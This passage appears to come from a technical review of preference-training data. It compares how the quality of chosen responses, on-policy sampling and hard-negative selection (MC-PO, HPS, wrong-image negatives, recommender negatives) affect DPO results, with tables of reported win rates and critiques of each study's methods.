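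### When the chosen response matters more

In all the methods that select pairs, the chosen and rejected responses change together. Pan, Cai and colleagues varied them separately in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They gave each prompt five responses, ranked from best to worst by a reward model, and trained Tulu 3 8B on different combinations. Its win rate was 12.7% before DPO. These are the results on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs:

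| Quality of the response that varies | Chosen varies, rejected is the worst (%) | Rejected varies, chosen is the best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Best | 36.5 | – |

Improving the chosen response added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 2.9. In this table, worse rejected responses gave steadily better results, but as Pan and colleagues say, their results as a whole show no consistent trend with the quality of the rejected response.

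Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap, so a second experiment varied the two separately. With the average gap held at about 3.5 reward points, better chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With the gap held at about 1.4, the win rate rose from 21.3% to 28.4%. When the chosen responses stayed the same, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added only 1.4 percentage points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

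One of the two reasons their theory gives to expect this comes from the formula for DPO's optimum, which also underlies the ideal rejected distribution of Won and colleagues. If rejected responses come from the reference model and β = 1, the optimum is the distribution of the chosen responses, so their quality limits the trained model's. The argument is weaker at the usual β of 0.1 or less, because the formula then raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power or more, which favours the most distinctive chosen responses over typical ones.

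The other reason concerns training in which the chosen responses are fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. While the leads are small, every pair weight is close to one half. Since ∇log π averages zero over the model's own responses, the rejected term drops out of the DPO gradient and leaves

−(β/2) · average of ∇log π(chosen)

This is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses, times β/2. The next term in the approximation mainly penalizes moving away from the reference model. On UltraFeedback, supervised training reached 35.8% and DPO with on-policy rejected responses reached 37.6%. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the figures were 18.7% and 19.0%. The derivation assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent, an assumption that fails when a judge picks the better of two samples.

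Supervised training on UltraFeedback's chosen responses had severely degraded Llama-3-8B in the MixDPO experiments. Pang's group used the dataset's original choices, while Pan's group added responses from Mistral models to the pool and trained on the best of them. The starting models and judges also differed, but such a large difference in results fits the view that the quality of the chosen response matters a great deal.

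The choice of rejected response still matters. In Xiao's table, pairing the best of 400 responses with one at μ + 2σ gave a win rate of 28.4%, while pairing it with an average one gave 48.2%. Pan and colleagues didn't test near-ties in this way, since their smallest average gap was 1.3 reward points. They acknowledge that DPO has nothing to learn when the chosen and rejected responses are alike. The chosen response seems to matter more once the rejected one is clearly worse.

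In search, the dataset usually determines the positive, so researchers have concentrated on the negatives. A developer who samples responses from a model can improve both the chosen and the rejected response, and these results suggest focusing mostly on the chosen one.

### On-policy and refreshed pairs

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argued in 2024 that preference training should use on-policy responses, even poor ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested how far this advice holds. They trained three models for two rounds, each time using either UltraFeedback's existing responses, which came from other models, or new ones from the model in training. The same judge model labelled all the pairs:

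| Pairs in each round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Existing | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Existing, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then existing | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

On-policy pairs were better for Llama in every comparison. Zephyr, which had not yet had any preference training, gained more from existing pairs at first and then from on-policy ones. Phi-2, a much smaller model, always did better with existing pairs. Sun and colleagues propose that training has an early stage, in which the model needs diverse responses, and a later stage, in which it needs high-quality ones. More simply, much of this may be because a weak model rarely writes a good response, so its on-policy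 pairs have poor chosen responses.

When Yuksel and colleagues refreshed their negatives for retrieval, each query kept its original positive. In preference training, however, on-policy sampling usually replaces both the chosen and rejected responses, so it can make the chosen response worse.

Pan and colleagues came closer to the retrieval setting by adding on-policy responses only as rejected ones. With good chosen responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% gave 39.2%. With poor chosen responses, the same changes raised it from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%, respectively. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to about 56.5 with good chosen responses. Still, a small share of fresh rejected responses was enough to clearly raise the win rate, much as Yuksel's retrievers seemed to get most of their benefit from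 the first refresh.

Llama's second round also resembles training a retriever on stale negatives. Another round on existing pairs added 0.1 points, while a round on on-policy pairs added 12.8. Zephyr's best sequence resembles NeoMME's, which trains on ordinary in-batch negatives before the model mines its own.

### Length, labels and judges

All these studies report length-controlled win rates, but that doesn't remove length differences from the training data. In Sun's experiment, the data that gave the higher win rate also gave the longer answers in eight of nine comparisons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours long responses. When Pang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B, its raw win rate was nearly twice DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower.

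Qi and colleagues tested the effect of length directly for reward models, but not for DPO. A reward model trained on a random tenth of Skywork ranked 71.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 73.0% for the tenth with the longest responses and 75.9% for their own selection. Selecting for length alone therefore achieved a little over a quarter of their method's gain over random selection.

The scoring models and labels are also imperfect. Sun and colleagues used one judge for all their pairs, which makes the two kinds of data comparable but doesn't remove that judge's errors. Xiao and colleagues found that their practical recipe still improved with more samples when they used a second reward model, but they did not repeat the comparison of 21 combinations. Pang and colleagues describe their swap of the two hardest tenths as a test of noisy ratings, but it changed which pairs went to DPO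 without changing any labels, so it doesn't test for flipped preferences.

The judge in the evaluation can matter as much as the training method. Using GPT-4.1 as the judge, Pang and colleagues measured a 9.4% win rate for a published DPO version of Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues list 18.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, for what appears to be the same model. Selective DPO with Llama-3-8B beat DPO by 6.7 points in Gao's evaluation and trailed it by 0.5 in Pang's, although each group trained its own version.

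Tests with checkable answers often show much smaller effects. When Pan and colleagues improved UltraFeedback's chosen responses from low quality to the best, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 10.7 points, but scores rose by only 1.1 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on the instruction-following test IFEval.

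## Trials of hard-negative methods in preference training

In most experiments on pair difficulty, researchers fixed the pairs before training. Retrieval engineers learned to keep choosing negatives during training, and several groups have built this idea into preference training. Their methods usually beat plain DPO, but they often change several things at once. A fair test of hardness would compare equal numbers of hard and random rejected responses that are equally recent.

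### MC-PO

Chen and colleagues derived DPO as a form of likelihood estimation and built the MC-PO algorithm on that derivation. MC-PO needs several candidate responses for each prompt. During training, it computes each candidate's implicit reward h under the current model and draws one candidate with probability proportional to exp(h). The usual DPO loss then compares this candidate with the chosen response. If five candidates have implicit rewards of −1, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, their chances of being drawn are about 5%, 15%, 15%, 24% and 40%.

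All implicit rewards are zero at the first step, so MC-PO draws negatives at random and becomes selective only as the model changes. As printed, the algorithm also includes the chosen response among the candidates, so it can pair that response with itself, which produces no gradient. In theory the draw should repeat many times, with each round starting from the last pick, but Chen and colleagues run one round to save time. Training still takes about 30% longer than with DPO.

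They trained two models on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from different language models. The top response was the chosen one. They discarded the second to reduce label noise, much as some retrieval engineers skip the highest-ranked passages. DPO used a random one of the other five. These are raw win rates against GPT-4, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Model | Benchmark | DPO | MC-PO |
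|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |

The largest gain is 10.7 points, for Mistral on Arena-Hard, but the DPO runs varied so much that this is only about 1.5 standard errors. Llama's 3.5-point gain on the same benchmark is better evidence.

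To isolate the effect of hardness, Chen and colleagues tried always choosing the candidate with the highest implicit reward as the rejected response, or always the one with the lowest. With all five candidates available, choosing the highest did about as well as MC-PO's weighted draw, while choosing the lowest did worse and varied more between runs. This comparison keeps the loss and the number of rejected responses the same, but it may exaggerate the value of hardness. Choosing the lowest pushes down the response that training has already pushed down most, which is when the squeezing effect should be strongest.

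Random draws are a fairer baseline, and Chen and colleagues also varied how many rejected responses each prompt had in the loss. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Rejected responses | AlpacaEval 2, random | AlpacaEval 2, MC-PO | Arena-Hard, random | Arena-Hard, MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 33.7 | 36.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 34.4 | 37.4 | 61.2 | 66.2 |

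Adding random responses barely helped, while adding responses that MC-PO selected raised scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Training DPO on every pair took four times as long and reached only 34.2% and 59.6%. So neither the number of rejected responses nor extra compute explains MC-PO's advantage in this setting.

Another test shows that results depend heavily on how "hard" is defined. Chen and colleagues copied each chosen response, swapped two of its tokens and added the copy to the candidates. Judged by wording, these copies are about as hard as a rejected response can be. DPO trained only against them had a win rate of 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2. DPO reached 23.6% with random draws from the enlarged set, and MC-PO reached 29.0%. Chen and colleagues call MC-PO robust to this noise, though the noise still lowered its win rate by about seven points. The model probably soon learns to make the garbled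 copies less likely, which lowers their implicit reward and makes MC-PO draw them less often.

### Fresh responses

The online version, OnMC-PO, divides training into three parts. Before each part, the current model writes six new responses to every prompt. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, picks the best as the chosen response, and MC-PO's draw selects the rejected one. Online DPO does the same with a random rejected response. Together with the offline runs, this gives a test of both hardness and freshness, here for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

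| Benchmark | Responses | Random rejected | MC-PO's draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Written once | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Refreshed | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Arena-Hard | Written once | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| Arena-Hard | Refreshed | 73.3 | 77.7 |

On AlpacaEval 2, refreshing the responses added 8.4 points to DPO's score, and hard selection then added nothing. Chen and colleagues report 72.63 both with and without hard selection, so one of the two scores might be a copying error. On Arena-Hard, refreshing lowered DPO's score, and hard selection added 4.4 points. Refreshing also replaces the chosen responses, so the AlpacaEval gain may not come from better rejected ones.

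### Hard Preference Sampling

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, cite FaceNet and the hardness-weighted loss of Robinson and colleagues as models, but they take hardness from a separate reward model. A rejected response is hard if its reward is close to the chosen one's, so these are pairs with a small quality gap. Zou and colleagues generate 100 responses per prompt, score them, and draw one rejected response with probability

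q(y) = exp(γ · reward(y)) / Σ exp(γ · reward)

where γ plays the role of Robinson's concentration parameter and the sum covers the N rejected responses. If we put the drawn response into their printed loss, it simplifies to

loss = −log σ( u − log(N·q(y)) )

where u is the chosen response's lead. The loss therefore demands a larger lead over responses with an above-average chance of selection. With N = 100 and q = 0.05, the extra lead is log 5, or 1.6, which raises the pair weight at the first step from 0.5 to 0.83. Hardness counts twice, once in the draw and once in the loss. Offset DPO does the opposite and asks for a smaller lead when the preference is weak.

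In the experiments, γ rises from −5 to 5 over the course of training. A negative γ favours the worst responses, so the model trains on easy pairs first and hard ones later. The DPO baseline pairs the best response with the worst, which Xiao and colleagues had found to be a poor choice when the pool is large. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with the lead given before multiplying by β:

| Dataset | Method | Overlap with preferred answer (BLEU) | Reward from another model | Lead |
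|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 0.230 | 0.431 | 0.35 |
| HH-RLHF | HPS | 0.232 | 0.430 | 2.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | DPO | 0.306 | 0.417 | −5.44 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | HPS | 0.306 | 0.407 | −5.36 |

The only large change was on HH-RLHF, in the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. Zou and colleagues treat a larger lead as a sign of fewer harmful answers, but the loss trains the lead directly, and the lead can grow even as the chosen response becomes less probable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both methods moved the model towards the rejected responses, perhaps because the reward model that ranked the training data disagreed with the human labels in the test pairs.

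Other evidence favours HPS more clearly. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, HPS beat DPO on 58.7% of HH-RLHF prompts, lost on 13.6% and tied on the rest. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts, and HPS averaged 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for DPO. The large lead under the Qwen judge is odd, because a reward model trained on human preferences scores the two methods equally.

Fine-tuning took 64.4 GPU-hours with HPS and 62.8 with DPO, so extra training compute can't explain the difference. But the main ablation varies the pool size but not γ, and it has no run with random rejected responses. The theory doesn't fill this gap, because the proof that HPS needs less data compares HPS with a loss that ranks all the responses, and the bound doesn't depend on γ.

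Other methods select for variety as well as difficulty. *AMPO* (2025) has the model write many responses and keeps a small set that covers both extremes of reward and several distinct meanings. *MASS-DPO* (2026) also picks several informative rejected responses per prompt.

### Wrong images as negatives

Models that describe images often mention things that aren't there. To reduce these hallucinations, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the chosen response fixed and vary the image (*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*). A correct description should gain more probability with the right image than with a wrong one. Their loss adds ordinary DPO on pairs of responses to an InfoNCE term over one right image and three wrong ones, which scores each image by the description's implicit reward given that image.

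This image loss lacks part of DPO's justification. In DPO, the rescaling factor Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Here each image makes a different prompt, so the factors differ and don't cancel.

Li and colleagues take wrong images from COCO, a large collection of photographs. They embed each image together with the prompt using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space. They then pass the difference between each wrong image's embedding and the right image's through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features. An image scores highly if the network rebuilds this difference badly or if the difference strongly activates the autoencoder's features. The method picks high-scoring images one at a time, with a bonus for images whose features differ from those of the images already chosen.

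Strong activity generally means that an image differs a lot from the right one, so this part of the score favours images that a search engineer would call easy, although Li and colleagues describe their negatives as hard. Their formula also divides each image's contribution by its probability of selection, as Blanc and Rendle do to remove bias, but the selection procedure isn't random and so doesn't supply such a probability.

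They trained on about 5,000 examples and compared several ways of choosing the images. The hallucination rate is from MMHal-Bench, the win rate from WildVision and the accuracy from MMVP, a test of fine visual detail. In each cell, the first figure is for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and the second for the 7-billion version:

| Wrong images | Hallucination rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
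|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO on responses only) | 18.8 / 11.5 | 51.2 / 68.6 | 71.3 / 78.0 |
| Three random | 16.7 / 16.7 | 48.6 / 67.8 | 74.3 / 78.3 |
| Three similar to the right image | 19.8 / 12.5 | 49.4 / 66.2 | 70.3 / 77.7 |
| One generated, two selected | 14.6 / 12.5 | 52.4 / 66.4 | 71.3 / 78.0 |
| Three selected | 13.5 / 11.5 | 52.4 / 68.4 | 72.0 / 79.0 |

Visually similar images, the closest equivalent to hard negatives in search, did no better overall than random ones. On the smaller model, they also did clearly worse than the mix with a generated image. On the larger model, the similar images and the mix scored nearly the same, and the similar images were slightly ahead on two of the three measures of another benchmark, HallusionBench. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so one answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

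The mix's lead over similar images doesn't show that generated images are better, because two of the three images in the mix came from Li and colleagues' own method. Their full method usually beat training on random images with the same loss and number of negatives. This suggests that the choice of images matters, though the benefit may come from variety instead of hardness. Using more than three images didn't help, and with five, results on one benchmark got worse.

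### Recommendation from a fixed catalogue

A recommender system predicts which item a user will want next. Developers can use a language model for this by describing the user's past purchases in the prompt and training it to write the title of the next one. That next purchase is the chosen response, and items the user hasn't bought are the rejected ones.

Softmax-DPO, a method from 2024, compares each purchase with several random items. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, give its loss, which rearranges to

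loss = −log [ exp(h₊) / ( exp(h₊) + Σⱼ exp(hⱼ) ) ]

where h₊ is the purchase's implicit reward and hⱼ is that of rejected item j. This restores a feature of InfoNCE that DPO lacks. Once training is under way, items with a higher implicit reward get a larger share of the push. At the first step all shares are equal, but the total weight grows with the number of items, from 0.5 with one to 0.75 with three. Some of the benefit of extra items could therefore come from larger updates.

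Ding and colleagues report that ranking improves with more rejected items. Most items in a catalogue are irrelevant to a given user, so a larger sample is more likely to contain a hard negative, as a larger batch is in SimCLR. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, extra random responses hardly helped, perhaps because all the candidates were answers to the same prompt.

Each extra item takes more memory and time because the language model has to process its title together with the user's history. Ding and colleagues avoid this by reusing the log-probabilities that the model has already computed for users with similar tastes in the same batch. This is an approximation, since those probabilities belong to other prompts, but it makes in-batch negatives practical. They also require a smaller lead over items that a conventional recommender identifies as doubtful negatives.

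*Improving LLM-based Recommendation with Self-Hard Negatives from Intermediate Layers* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes hard negatives from the layers just before the model's last one, which make weaker predictions. If these layers assign a wrong token at least a set fraction of the correct token's probability, the method adds a penalty for that token in the final output. The 95% rule in retrieval uses a similar threshold but discards candidates above it. A small recommender model adjusts the penalty for each token to limit the damage from false negatives.

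### Random, hardest and top-50 items

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*, compared ways of choosing the rejected item directly. Their recommender is a small network that scores every item in the catalogue, so it can find the hardest negative exactly. They tested it on Amazon reviews of toys and games, with 11,924 items and 19,412 users. Both measures are higher when the user's actual next item ranks nearer the top:

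| Rejected item | NDCG@5 | MRR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 0.0495 | 0.0430 |
| Random | 0.0491 | 0.0437 |
| Single hardest | 0.0497 | 0.0438 |
| Random pick from the 50 hardest | 0.0521 | 0.0463 |

With this many test users, each NDCG score should have a standard error of about 0.0014, so the first three scores are indistinguishable. The top-50 rule's lead is more credible, especially because it appears on both measures, but Huang and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

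They attribute the pattern to false negatives. The average user in this dataset has reviewed fewer than nine items, so most of the toys they would like are treated as negatives, and the highest-scoring negative is especially likely to be a toy they would buy. Suppose the top item is a false negative half the time, and an average item in the top 50 only 10% of the time. Always picking the top item then gives the wrong signal in half of all pairs and keeps penalizing the same toy until its score falls. Picking at random from the 50 gives the wrong signal in a tenth of pairs and selects any one toy only 2% of the time. Mid-ranked negatives worked well in retrieval for a similar reason.

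Random items are rarely false negatives, but they teach the model little. Huang and colleagues say that the gradients from random negatives vanish, which isn't true at the start of DPO, when every pair has a weight of 0.5. More likely, the updates push down items that were already near the bottom of the ranking. The training objective includes a cross-entropy term that already pushes down every item except the target in proportion to its probability. Random DPO pairs add little to that, while pairs with negatives from the recommender's top 50 add emphasis where it makes mistakes.

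The false-negative explanation is plausible, but nobody has counted the false negatives. Huang and colleagues point out that hard negatives outscored the true next items before DPO, but this is expected when negatives are selected by score. They also found that pools of 10 and 100 items did worse than a pool of 50. False negatives could explain the result for 10. Huang and colleagues attribute the result for 100 to the items becoming too easy, which is less convincing because the top 100 items are still less than 1% of the catalogue. The dataset records what users reviewed later, so a researcher could check how often each selection rule penalizes a future purchase.

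*Mult-DPO* (2026) reports an improvement with much harder negatives. At the start of each epoch, it draws new ones from the current model's distribution at a temperature of 0.1, so an item twice as probable as another is about 1,000 times as likely to be drawn. This comes close to always choosing the hardest item. Perhaps these negatives do less damage because *Mult-DPO* trains on several positives per user, which leaves fewer of the user's known favourites among the negatives. The negatives are also fresher, so the improvement can't be attributed to hardness alone.

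Recommendation uses candidates like those in retrieval, but its training can resemble a chatbot's. A shop can rank its whole catalogue, and one user's purchase is a valid candidate for another user. Users have given no opinion on most items, so false negatives are common. But if a language model writes the titles token by token, two titles that share words can interfere with each other, as similar responses do in DPO.

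Huang and colleagues overstate the contrast with chatbots by calling rejected responses strictly incorrect, since some are good answers that came second. Still, the argument for avoiding the hardest candidates is weaker for judged preference pairs than for toys a shopper didn't buy, because a judge has at least compared the rejected response with the chosen one.

### Missing measurements and null results

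The main results for MC-PO, HPS, the image method and the top-50 rule don't include the chosen response's probability, so we can't tell whether their hard negatives cause likelihood displacement or help prevent it. This uncertainty matters most for MC-PO, since training against near-copies ruined the model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the cross-entropy term directly raises the correct item's probability and may offset any harm from the DPO term.

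Most published null results are in the ablation tables of papers that report an improvement. For example, similar images did no better than random ones, and a hardest toy added almost nothing. Each trial was run by the group that proposed the method, and researchers whose method failed had less reason to publish, so the reported gains are probably too high on average.

A more informative trial would again compare random and MC-PO draws, both with candidates written once and with refreshed candidates, while keeping the chosen responses fixed. The researchers could also report the chosen responses' log-probabilities with almost no extra computation, because the DPO loss already requires them at every step.
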